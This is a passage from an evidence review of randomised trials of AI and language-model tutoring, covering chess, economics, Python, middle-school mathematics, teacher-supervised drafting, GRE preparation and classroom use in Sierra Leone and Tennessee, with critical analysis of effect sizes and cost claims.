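Everyone played training games against a chess engine set to their own level. At critical positions, the platform alerted players that there was a best move to find, but didn't reveal it. After the player moved, it either confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained it. Some players, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. According to the project page *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the button was the only difference between the groups. The trial therefore tests the timing of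 help, not how well a language model explains things.

Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks after the training ended. Percentage gains depend on where players start, so these figures cannot be compared with effects in standard deviations. Both groups improved more than club members who had not joined the study, which suggests that the button reduced learning without eliminating it, though this comparison is weaker because joining was voluntary.

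Players pressed the button about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last. They also played 24% fewer training games than the other group. If improvement rose in proportion to games played, 24% fewer games would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%, so the missing games explain less than half of the shortfall. Most of the rest probably came from what players did during the games. The losses came mainly from requests for help with positions that were hard for the player but within reach, while requests on trivial or hopelessly difficult positions made little difference. Because players chose when to ask, the evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the difference between the groups, but the pattern fits Bjork and Bjork's account of desirable difficulties.

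Unlike the Turkish students with the open chatbot, the chess players knew that relying on help could hold back their learning. One told the researchers that using the button "won't win me games against humans later on". Asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of players with the button picked training with no tips, the most popular answer. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less learning by having the button, but stronger players lost no less than weaker ones.

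If knowing the danger doesn't stop people, a designer can make help less convenient. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked a simulated assistant for help more often when each request cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone, though they may have been the people who found the puzzles hardest. Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before they see a hint, or limiting the number of requests, but the chess trial tested neither idea.

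### Ten minutes alone with a textbook

Fischer and colleagues tested a much longer wait in a Berlin laboratory in February 2025. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an introductory economics textbook. Immediately afterward, the students took a test without the text and earned €0.25 for each correct answer. One group only read, another had a tutor based on GPT-4 beside the text throughout, and a third got the same tutor after ten minutes of reading. Nobody could take notes or finish early.

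Fischer and colleagues predicted that making students wait for the tutor would help, because they would read before asking questions. But free access gave a larger gain over reading alone (0.34 SD) than delayed access did (0.13 SD, not significant). The difference between the two tutor groups is uncertain (p = 0.066), so the trial is better evidence that the wait didn't help than that it did harm.

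Students with free access read for nearly six minutes before their first question and asked more as the session went on. The other group asked many questions as soon as the tutor became available, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think these students had accumulated confusions that the first group resolved as they arose. A simpler possibility is that free access gave students ten more minutes with the tutor. The experiment changed both the order of study and the time available for questions, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

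The students would have done worse by following their own advice. Those who had used the tutor recommended reading for about 15 minutes before turning to it, and those who had only read recommended 17. The group with free access to the tutor read for far less time and did best.

### Finding the move and following the text

The chess players did better with less control over help, while the students in Berlin did, if anything, better with more. The most likely reason is that the button gave the chess players the good moves they were training to find. The Berlin students were preparing for questions they had not seen, so they had no exercise to hand over to the tutor. The tutor could add explanations to the text, but the students still had to understand the material.

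The restricted groups also differed in when they got help. Chess players without the button got it at moments the platform had picked because the position was important. The Berlin students who had to wait got no help for ten minutes, whether or not they were stuck.

The length of a study also matters. The chess players' requests doubled over 12 weeks, and 25 minutes is too short for such a habit to form. The Berlin students also had to stay until the end, whereas the chess players could play less. Free access to a tutor might therefore work less well over a term of reading at home than it did in the laboratory, at least for some students. In Berlin, students who cared little about being bored gained 0.50 SD from having a tutor, and the others gained almost nothing. This was one of five such splits of a modest sample, so the result is only suggestive.

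A tutor can also withhold help until the student has attempted the problem, as Kim and colleagues (2025) did with AI tutoring on a mathematics practice platform, according to Contractor and Reyes. Unlike a ten-minute wait, this rule adjusts to each student's pace. It also preserves the attempt that made explanations more useful in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. However, students may be able to get help by typing any number into the answer box.

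An even stricter rule is to offer help only after a mistake, and some evidence from chess supports it. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert analyzed data on 52,000 players from an online platform and found that AI feedback on failures raised later performance, while feedback on successes lowered it. When players chose for themselves, they were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success.

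### How a program picks the next problem

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues let all students ask for help when they wanted it and varied only the order of the problems. They ran the trial in a five-month Python course for high-school students in Taipei in the first half of 2025. Each of the ten modules had a bank of 40 practice problems at four levels of difficulty, and students usually did 15 of them. Everyone had the same GPT-4o tutor, which was instructed to withhold answers. Half the students got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each new problem using reinforcement learning, a family of methods for choosing actions based on their long-run results.

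Older adaptive tutors estimate what a student knows from whether her answers are right. In this course, hardly anyone's code worked the first time, and everyone had to resubmit until it did, so correctness was a poor measure of what each student knew. The number of submissions is more informative, but counting every one would make a student who resubmits to fix a typo look weaker than she is. A language model therefore compares her successive versions and counts only substantive changes, such as adding a check that an internet address has four parts, not adding spaces around an operator. A language model also rates her conversations with the tutor, giving a higher rating for asking what a variable stands for than for asking for the answer.

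The program then describes her with three numbers: how many serious attempts she needs at the start of a module, how many she will need once she has mastered it, and how fast she moves from the first number to the second. Since it cannot observe these numbers, it keeps a large set of imaginary students, drawn from a pilot study, and gives each a probability of matching her. Her survey answers and her work in earlier modules set the starting probabilities.

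Each problem the student solves changes the probabilities. In a simplified case, the program considers only two imaginary students, both equally likely. The slow learner would need four serious attempts on average at the next problem, and the fast learner two. The program assumes that actual attempts vary around the average according to a Poisson distribution, which gives the slow learner a 0.147 chance of needing exactly two attempts and the fast learner a 0.271 chance. If the real student needs two, the probability that she is the fast learner rises from 0.5 to 0.271 / (0.271 + 0.147), or about 0.65.

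To choose a problem, the program simulates many sequences of difficulty levels, finds the one that leaves the student with the greatest mastery, and assigns only the first problem in that sequence. After she solves it, the program updates the probabilities and plans again. It assumes that harder problems teach more. Chung and colleagues had little pilot data and based many of their design choices on intuition, so the trial is the test of whether the method works.

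On a supervised written exam, students who got problems in a personalised order scored 0.15 SD higher than students who got them in a fixed order, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.28 SD. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, leaving out those who dropped out, those whom staff flagged for cheating, and some whose programme was not comparable. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Randomly varying the teaching style in the tutor's instructions made no detectable difference to exam scores.

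Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but the personalised group worked on them for longer. The Hechinger Report says that group practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the others. Over ten modules, that is at least five extra hours. In Chung and colleagues' analysis, the extra time and attempts account for essentially the whole gain. They write that the gain required no more instruction time, which is true of the lessons, but the students spent more of their own time practising. The extra practice was voluntary, so it can be credited to the program if better-matched problems kept students working. The trial cannot show whether students would have learned as much from a fixed list of problems if they had worked on it for an hour.

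The program also set harder problems on average, which is another possible cause. Chung and colleagues discount this because difficulty did not significantly predict exam scores in their pilot, but that analysis had 28 students, too few to rule out an effect.

### Converting 0.15 SD into months of schooling

Chung and colleagues describe the 0.15 SD gain as equal to as much as six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates", although the course lasted five months. They take a year of school in countries such as the United States and Finland to be worth 0.20 to 0.30 SD, so 0.15 SD is half to three quarters of a year. If they had used the lower benchmark in the same World Bank framework, 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, the gain would have been worth up to a full year.

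The arithmetic is right, but the two kinds of SD measure different things. The slower benchmark seems to describe yearly literacy growth in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*. That essay finds the same conversion behind large claims for AI tutors in Africa. Teenagers' literacy grows slowly because they can already read, while someone who has never programmed can learn a good deal of Python in an afternoon. The 0.15 SD comes from an exam on one Python course that volunteers took partly to strengthen their college applications.

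Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The result depends greatly on the comparison used. If students learned at the rate the Middlebury control group improved on its short quiz, 0.15 SD would equal about five minutes of study. A meaningful conversion would divide the gain by the amount of Python that students with the fixed order learned in a month, which would require everyone to take a comparable exam at the start. The gain would move a student from the middle of the fixed-order group to about its 56th percentile, which is useful for a change in the order of problems but much less than most of a school year of learning.

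### Three right answers in a row

A simpler way to choose the next problem is to keep a student on one kind until she can do it. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested this mastery rule with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In March 2026, the students spent one mathematics lesson on NUMI, a platform with short videos, exercises and worked solutions.

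The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to a tutor or no tutor and, separately, to a mastery rule or no rule. The rule required pupils to get three questions in a row right before moving on, while the others could move on when they liked. Pupils without the tutor saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. The tutor, a language model, led pupils through the solution in steps after their first mistake. Pupils with the tutor could also press a button for help with the first step of a new question. The button disappeared after each use until they had tried two more questions, so the platform controlled much of the timing, as it did for the chess players without the move button.

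Each pupil also practised one of two topics, again chosen at random. A week later, everyone took an unaided test with two questions on each topic. The questions on the unpractised topic are a check, because tutoring in one topic should not raise scores on the other.

Without the tutor, the mastery rule led pupils to complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and made them 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right. Yet they did no better on the test a week later. Only about a quarter of the extra questions ended in a right answer, so some pupils may have kept trying similar questions until they got three in a row right by luck.

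The tutor slowed pupils down. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise than those without it. After a mistake, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer. The last two figures compare only pupils who made mistakes, and the tutor affected who made them, so they are weaker evidence than the test.

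On the test question that matched the first exercise, 40.2% of pupils with both the tutor and the mastery rule were right, compared with 37.0% of those with the rule alone (p = 0.065). On the matching question from the topic they had not practised, the two groups did about equally well. The 3.2-point gain is roughly 0.06 SD, compared with a gain of 4.3 points from practising with neither the tutor nor the rule. Without the mastery rule, the tutor made practically no difference to test results. This fits the researchers' prediction that pupils use help better when they cannot move on without understanding, but the evidence comes from one question and the result could be chance. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints that it has some positive value".

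Fewer pupils with the tutor reached the later questions, so a class that used it for a whole unit might cover less. Heavy use caused some of the delay by slowing the platform early in the week. This affected the tutor more than the worked solutions because the tutor needed more exchanges with each pupil. The tutor's advantage after a mistake was larger on Thursday and Friday, when the platform ran faster.

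## Language models beside human tutors

The language model tutors in Taipei and Tennessee and the Harvard physics tutor taught students with no human tutor in the conversation. A language model can also work alongside a human tutor, either by drafting each message for the tutor to approve or by suggesting replies when the tutor asks for them. Only a model that replaces the human tutor saves all of the tutor's wages.

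### How much human tutors achieve

In *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), Bloom reported a 2 SD gain for tutored children, enough to take an average student to about the 98th percentile of an ordinary class. But the tutored children also took regular tests, got corrections and had to score 90% before moving on. Whole classes with a similar rule but an 80% threshold gained about 1 SD without individual tutors. Some of the 2 SD therefore came from the testing and the higher threshold.

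*The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2011) reviewed experiments that compared human tutors, computer tutors and teaching the same content without a tutor. Human tutors had an effect of 0.79 SD, well under half of Bloom's figure. Computer tutors that responded to each step of a student's work had an effect of 0.76 SD, while those that checked only the final answer had an effect of 0.31 SD. In subjects that developers had programmed in detail, computers had come close to human tutors more than a decade before ChatGPT. Language models can tutor in almost any subject without such subject-specific programming.

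Even the 0.79 SD estimate comes largely from short experiments, so the 0.29 SD average for structured human tutoring remains the better benchmark for a school programme.

### Drafts for a teacher to approve

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial of the drafting arrangement by Google and Eedi, a British company with a mathematics platform for schools. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. Pupils answered multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matched a known misconception. After a wrong answer to the first question on a topic, 91 pupils got a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that misconception, and the other 74 got a typed chat.

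For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether a qualified teacher would write the messages alone or supervise LearnLM. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and the likely misconception, with instructions to ask short questions and withhold the answer. The teacher could send each draft, edit it or replace it, and pupils could not tell which kind of chat they were in. Teachers sent 76.4% of the drafts with at most two characters changed, often to remove an emoji.

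The table shows the estimated success rates, adjusted for pupils' earlier performance.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | Any later question on the topic | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Teacher alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a teacher supervising | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The second try is a poor test of learning, because the pupil had often just worked out the answer in the chat. The question on the next topic is a better test, because pupils answered it without help and it covered new material that built on the last topic. Pupils who had chatted with the supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better on it than those who had chatted with a teacher alone. The margin of error runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that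 the LearnLM pupils really did better.

That probability is likely too high. The comparison uses 704 answers from at most 74 pupils, about ten each, and the analysis adjusts for pupils' earlier scores but does not appear to account for repeated answers from the same pupil. The comparison also includes only pupils who went on to the next topic the same day, which happened after 75% of the chats with a teacher alone and 70% of those with LearnLM. If the pupils who stopped were the slower ones, the comparison favours LearnLM. The trial is good evidence that supervised drafts taught about as well as teachers did over a few minutes, but weak evidence that they taught better.

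The trial doesn't show how LearnLM performs alone, because teachers checked every message before pupils saw it. A typical chat had about eight drafts, and teachers changed roughly a quarter of them, or two per chat. In 44% of those changes, the teacher was adjusting the pace, usually to let a pupil move on when LearnLM would have kept asking questions. One teacher said that pupils often "just got frustrated" and lost interest. Without a supervisor, some of them might have left the chat or stopped trying, though most of the edits may have made no difference. FutureEd's *Research Notes* concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own, but showing that would require a group of pupils who received unedited messages.

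Supervising LearnLM may also have made the teachers better at tutoring alone. The same 17 teachers did both, and three of the five interviewed said they had learned new ways of questioning or explaining from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in their own chats, the trial understates the difference between supervised LearnLM and teachers working alone.

Eedi's *Launched* calls the first findings "signposts, not conclusions" and announces a second trial, with 1,525 pupils in ten schools over 12 weeks. The registered plan, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), fixes two weaknesses of the first trial by keeping each pupil with one kind of help throughout and using an independent standardised test, STAR Maths, as the main outcome. Two groups have an AI tutor, and in one of them the tutor also receives each pupil's history of answers and misconceptions.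 Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none appear to be public yet. The results will not show how well the model teaches alone either, because a human tutor again checks every message.

### Advice when the tutor asks for it

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a button that tutors can press for help with a difficult moment in a typed session. GPT-4 then receives the lesson topic and the last ten messages, with names removed, and suggests three replies, each based on a different strategy, such as giving a hint or asking a simpler question. The tutor can edit one, ask for another or ignore them all and write her own. The researchers based GPT-4's instructions on recordings of experienced teachers reasoning aloud about pupils' mistakes.

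The trial ran from March to May 2024 with the American company FEV Tutor in a southern school district. The researchers randomly gave half the tutors the button. The analysis covered 783 tutors and their 1,013 pupils, who were mostly in grades 3 to 6 and behind in mathematics. Pupils worked with whichever tutor was free when they logged in, so the same child might have a tutor with the button one day and a tutor without it the next. Each lesson ended with an "exit ticket", a short test that pupils had to pass without the tutor's help before the next lesson.

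Pupils passed 66% of the time when their tutor had the button and 62% when the tutor did not (p < 0.01). Tutors used the button in only 29% of the sessions in which they had it. If the training that came with the button had no effect by itself, this implies that pass rates rose by about 14 percentage points in the sessions where tutors used it.

The gain was larger for weaker tutors. The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% among the third of tutors with the lowest ratings from FEV, and from 61% to 68% among the least experienced third. The best tutors' pupils hardly gained, which makes sense if the suggestions mostly replace skills that good tutors already have. This pattern is less certain than the overall effect. In the regression behind these figures, the gain was about 6 points larger for low-rated tutors than for high-rated ones, with a margin of error of 7 points either way.

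Wang and colleagues trained software to classify tutors' messages and applied it to about 241,000 of them. Tutors with the button were more likely to ask pupils to explain their reasoning and less likely to offer generic praise such as "That's a good try!" These changes were small. The odds that a message asked for an explanation rose by 10%, but such requests made up only about 3% of messages. (FutureEd reports a rise of 10 percentage points, which would have more than quadrupled these requests.) Tutors sent about 57 messages per session, so the increase amounts to about one extra request every six sessions. That seems too little to explain a 4-point gain. The suggestions may have helped more by giving tutors clearer ways to explain things. Several tutors mentioned this in interviews, though others found the wording too advanced for the children.

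Nobody measured whether tutors taught better after they lost access to the tool, which would show whether they had learned from it. The trial found no effect on pupils' year-end mathematics test scores, but it was unlikely to detect one because most pupils had few sessions with the tool. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full year with it would add 0.024 SD, and that a trial would need about 16,000 pupils to confirm a gain that small. To estimate the gain, they assume that each extra exit ticket passed raises the year-end score by as much as the correlation between the two implies.

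The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. Wang and colleagues compare this with a published estimate of at least $4,800 a year to coach one teacher. The $20 comes on top of the tutor's pay, so the tool improves tutoring without making it cheaper.

### Models alone against expert tutors

*StudentBench*, published in September 2026 by the AI division of the recruitment company Handshake, compares models tutoring on their own with expert human tutors. The 2,383 participants, most of them aged 18 to 24, took a 27-question test modelled on the GRE in either mathematics or verbal reasoning. They reviewed their mistakes, spent an hour in one of three conditions and took a second test with different questions of matching difficulty. About half took the two tests in the opposite order, so that an easier second test would not be mistaken for learning.

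In one condition, participants chatted by text with one of 13 AI tutors, which planned the lesson, wrote practice problems and answered questions. In another, participants had a video call with a human tutor who had written GRE questions professionally or taught GRE preparation for at least five years. The control group watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Neither kind of tutor saw the second test.

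After adjustment for starting scores, people with a human tutor improved by 14.9 percentage points and the control group by 7.8, so about half of the tutored group's improvement would have happened anyway, through practice and reviewing mistakes. Compared with the control group, people with an AI tutor, taken together, improved by 6.2 points more, or between one and two more correct answers, and people with a human tutor improved by 7.0 points more.

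Finding no significant difference between two tutors doesn't show that they are equally good. To test for equivalence, researchers choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore and check whether the data rule out anything larger. Here that margin was 0.25 SD, or 4.1 percentage points. The AI tutors came out 0.6 points behind the human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the result counts as equivalence (p = 0.015).

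The equivalence margin is generous. Human tutoring beat the control condition by only 7 points, so an AI tutor that delivered less than half of that benefit could still have passed the test. The result was better than the test required, since a gap of more than about 2 points looks unlikely. But equivalence held for mathematics and not for verbal reasoning, where the AI tutors were 2.2 points behind and human tutors were probably better.

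The study also had few human tutors. Nine taught each subject, in 140 sessions, and 102 of those sessions were linked by a shared tutor or a student who took both subjects. Adjusting for these links leaves the test with very little independent information. A simpler check that also grouped students by tutor, but did not adjust for starting scores, did not establish equivalence in either subject. The original result still held when the researchers dropped everyone who took both subjects, and when they left out each human tutor in turn. It is reasonable to conclude that current models come close to these particular experts in an hour of GRE preparation. The study doesn't show that they match expert tutors in general or over a term.

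It also doesn't show what the conversation added, because no group spent the hour on practice problems alone. The VanLehn review suggests that regular feedback on each step is enough to produce much of the gain, so a good set of problems with worked solutions might have done well too. The second test came right after the session, so it couldn't measure whether the learning lasted.

### What a point of learning costs

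*StudentBench* claims that one AI tutor, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human experts at 918 times lower cost per point gained. Gemma is a small Google model that anyone can download. Its computing cost was $0.067 per session and its students gained 12.7 points, or about half a cent per point. With a human tutor at $75 an hour, students gained 15.6 points, at $4.81 per point.

These calculations count the whole improvement as each tutor's effect, including the part that the control group made without a tutor. Using adjusted gains and subtracting the control group's 7.8 points roughly doubles the cost per point for both. The table also includes the Eedi trial, for which Google and Eedi published costs per session. For Eedi, the gain is the number of extra pupils in every hundred who got the next topic's first question right, compared with pupils who had only a hint. The two trials measure gains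 in different units, so the figures can be compared only within each trial.

| Tutoring | Cost per session | Gain over the comparison group | Cost per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE, human expert | $75 | 7.1 points | $10.56 per point |
| GRE, Gemma 4 31B alone | $0.067 | 5.3 points | $0.013 per point |
| Eedi, teacher alone | £0.997 | 4.6 pupils per 100 | £22 per extra pupil |
| Eedi, LearnLM with a teacher | £0.861 | 10.1 pupils per 100 | £8.50 per extra pupil |

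Gemma is still about 840 times cheaper per point. The evidence that it matched the experts is weaker than the evidence for the saving, because it only just passed its equivalence test (p = 0.044), one of 12 that the researchers ran without correcting for the number of tests. Choosing the best ratio from a dozen models also favours whichever is cheapest. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21.24 per session, only three and a half times less than the human rate of $75. That rate is one test-preparation firm's published price from 2018. It covers the firm's overheads, while the models' figures leave out the cost of building and running a service.

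Most of the saving disappears when a teacher approves every message, as the Eedi figures show. LearnLM's computing cost less than half a penny per session, and nearly all the rest was the teacher's time. In a simulation with tutors playing the pupils, teachers using LearnLM's drafts handled 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, but each chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the cost per chat fell by only 14%. The lower cost per extra pupil in the table comes mostly from the larger gain, which is uncertain. If the teachers and LearnLM taught equally well, the 14% would be the whole saving. Even that may be optimistic, because the simulation measured how many chats teachers could manage just before they were overwhelmed.

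Lighter supervision would cost much less. If one adult, paid $25 an hour, looked after 25 students who were each working with Gemma, that would add $1 per student and raise the cost to about $0.20 per point, still only about one-fiftieth as much as the human tutor. The adult could keep students working and help when one got stuck, but could not check every message. No trial here measured how well students learn this way.

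Attendance matters more than the price of computing. The GRE participants received $50 for completing the study, yet in about 8% of otherwise eligible AI sessions they barely used the tutor, and the researchers excluded those sessions. Outside a study, unused sessions cost almost nothing, so the cost per point can look good even when most students learn nothing. If 20 of 100 students complete the hour with Gemma, the average gain across all 100 is about 1 point, compared with more than 6 if 90 of 100 keep an appointment with a human tutor.

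Students keep appointments partly because someone is expecting them. Human tutors also notice when a pupil is discouraged and remember the last session. In the Eedi trial, about a fifth of the teachers' edits changed the tone of LearnLM's drafts, and one teacher regretted that LearnLM could not greet a pupil it had already helped twice. The button in the American trial did not change how much pupils felt their tutors cared about them, but a person was always typing in that trial. None of these trials measured how much encouragement helps, and a test taken minutes after one session would miss most of its effect.

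Cost per point also leaves out the student's time. If an hour of a GRE candidate's time is worth $15, the session costs $15.07 with Gemma and $90 with the human tutor. The human tutor then costs about four and a half times as much per point gained.

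## Whole classes: teacher-led use and optional use

The GRE candidates spent an hour with a tutor because researchers paid them to. In ordinary schooling, either a teacher sets aside time for the tutor or students decide whether to use it. Whether use is teacher-led or optional seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the tutor.

### Gemini in half the mathematics lessons

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. It covered 48 classes in grades 7 and 8, with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, Gemini's study mode, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons, for a total of 12 hours over eight weeks in late 2025. The other classes kept their usual lessons.

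In each session, teachers introduced the topic, had pupils work on it in pairs with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up. They also wrote the pupils' starting prompts. In each pair, one pupil typed while the other took notes and helped think through Gemini's questions. They swapped roles every lesson, much as human pair programmers take turns.

An assessment company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half the questions covered that term's topics and half covered mathematics more broadly. After adjustment for starting scores, the Gemini classes finished 0.26 SD ahead, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.49 SD. They had started somewhat behind, and without the adjustment the gap is 0.22 SD and not statistically significant.

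Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, using the same low benchmark that can make the gain in the Taipei Python course look like a full year. The control classes' scores rose by 0.007 SD over the term, although that figure could be off by almost 0.2 SD either way. The control lessons therefore probably taught little of what the test measured, and a school with stronger mathematics teaching might gain less from Gemini.

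Pupils also sought solutions less over time, with conversations aimed at getting them falling from 25% of messages in the first week to 3% by the third. The accounts allowed only Guided Learning, so nobody could switch to the ordinary chatbot. Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. These percentages are approximate because a smaller Gemini model did the classification.

### Lesson time, equipment and guidance

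Neither extra lesson time nor teacher training can explain the gain in Sierra Leone. The Gemini sessions replaced ordinary lessons, and all the teachers took the same one-day course before the researchers assigned the classes. Many also taught classes both with and without Gemini.

The equipment and the lesson plan are harder to rule out as explanations. Pupils in the Gemini classes worked in pairs, with a tablet or computer for each pair, and followed a structure that teachers had to prepare in advance. A local charity, EducAid, placed a staff member in each school to charge the devices, fix technical problems and report cancelled lessons. No group had the devices, pair work and prepared lessons without Gemini. Teachers described pupils rushing to class, and some of that excitement could fade after eight weeks. Google and Fab AI accept that they tested a whole package, and write that the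 teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

An earlier World Bank trial in Nigeria is harder to interpret because it added lessons, so the extra teaching time may explain some of the gains. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, randomly offered some of 759 secondary pupils a six-week after-school programme in English. Pupils worked with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, and teachers guided the sessions, as Contractor and Reyes note. Pupils who got the offer scored 0.24 SD higher in English than those who did not, and 0.21 SD higher on the school's own exam. The exam result is more persuasive because the researchers did not design that exam around the programme.

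But the control group got no extra English teaching. Structured human tutoring raises scores by 0.29 SD on average, so several weeks of extra teaching in small supervised sessions might have produced much of the gain without a language model. Isolating Copilot's effect would have required a control group with the same teachers, computers and hours. The Nigerian result is good evidence for running such a programme where students would otherwise get no extra teaching, but weak evidence about what the language model added.

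### One click away in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) examines the opposite arrangement, in which pupils must practise on Khan Academy but can choose whether to talk to its tutor, Khanmigo. The study covered 18 middle schools over two school years in the Tennessee district that also hosted the one-lesson NUMI experiment. Pupils in the district who are behind in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, which set exercises at each pupil's level. Khanmigo was available alongside the exercises and gave hints but not answers.

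The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. In 14 of the 18 schools, control pupils also used practice programs, though none with a conversational tutor, so the trial compares two mixtures of practice.

Assignment to Khan Academy raised scores on a national mathematics test by 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.08 SD in the second. The average over both years is 0.06 SD (p < 0.10). Khan Academy uses pupils' scores on this test to place them, so its exercises may suit the test unusually well. Results from the state's own exam are still to come.

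To judge how much Khanmigo contributed, Oreopoulos and Low used a study of Khan Academy without it. Eames and colleagues (2026) estimated that an hour of practice on the platform raises scores on the same test by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classes that use it most efficiently. Pupils in the Tennessee trial practised for 10.8 hours in the second year, so their expected gain without AI was 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The measured gain was 0.08 SD. Practice alone could therefore account for the gain, although the comparison is not randomised and the tutor may have added a small benefit.

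The message logs make a large benefit unlikely. They cover 563 pupils in the second year, and 96% of them wrote to Khanmigo at least once. After that, the median pupil sent no message on two thirds of the days they practised, and none in 83% of the exercises where they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful.

| Messages pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions, such as a number | 39.4% |
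| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off the subject | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to judge, because a tutor that asks short questions invites short replies. Even so, questions and reasoning were rare. They made up 14.5% of messages, and pupils averaged 0.9 messages per exercise, so the average pupil sent about one such message every eight exercises, or roughly 23 over the year. Many pupils sent far fewer, since a minority did most of the writing.

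In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote, which suggests that having to click a button was not the obstacle. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way."

Getting pupils to log on may not be enough to raise their achievement. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised trials in which elementary pupils used an AI literacy platform either alone or with a human tutor in the room. Pupils were supposed to use it for an hour a week, but LA School Report puts average use at about two minutes in one district and five in the other. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, the tutors raised use but not achievement.

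Closer supervision may work better when the school's whole routine changes. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal improved how 83 government boarding schools in India organised Khan Academy practice. They attribute weak results elsewhere to the difficulty of fitting software into the school day rather than to the software itself.

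### How take-up shrinks an average

Suppose a tutor raises the score of each pupil who uses it by 0.30 SD and has no effect on anyone else. In a school where 90 of 100 pupils use it, the average gain across all 100 is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 SD. In a school where 15 of 100 use it, the average gain is 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 SD, one sixth as large, even though the tutor helps each user equally in both schools.

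The smaller effect is also much harder to detect. The number of pupils a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect one sixth as large requires 36 times as many pupils. A trial large enough to detect the effect in the first school would almost certainly miss it in the second.

Researchers can work backwards to estimate the effect on users, but the answer depends on who counts as a user. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes completed the 12 hours. Dividing the gain of 0.258 SD by 0.69 gives 0.37 SD, close to the 0.38 SD that Google and Fab AI report for completing them. This is only right if a pupil who stopped at 11 hours gained nothing. It also ignores the hours beyond 12, although classes averaged about 15. Google and Fab AI also estimate a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which makes 12 hours worth about 0.19 SD, half as much. The lower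 figure is the better guide for a school planning 12 hours.

The largest number from Tennessee depends on a similar choice. Pupils left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, but Oreopoulos and Low rightly kept them in the analysis, because dropping them would have removed the pupils who had done best. By spring 2026, only 58% of assigned pupils were still in the sessions. Dividing that term's measured effect of 0.074 SD by 0.58 gives 0.127 SD. The same method gives 0.14 SD for the whole second year.

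In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, wants readers to focus on the 0.14 SD estimate. It is a fair estimate of what a full year in the sessions could do, but if pupils who left kept some benefit, the division used to calculate it overstates the effect on those who stayed. The estimate also scales up the effect of the whole programme, so it isn't evidence that Khanmigo would do more if pupils wrote to it more often.

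Widespread use does not guarantee learning either. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in what appears to be the GPTutor trial, 59 of the 75 students with early access used the tools, but they did no better on the unaided midterm.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

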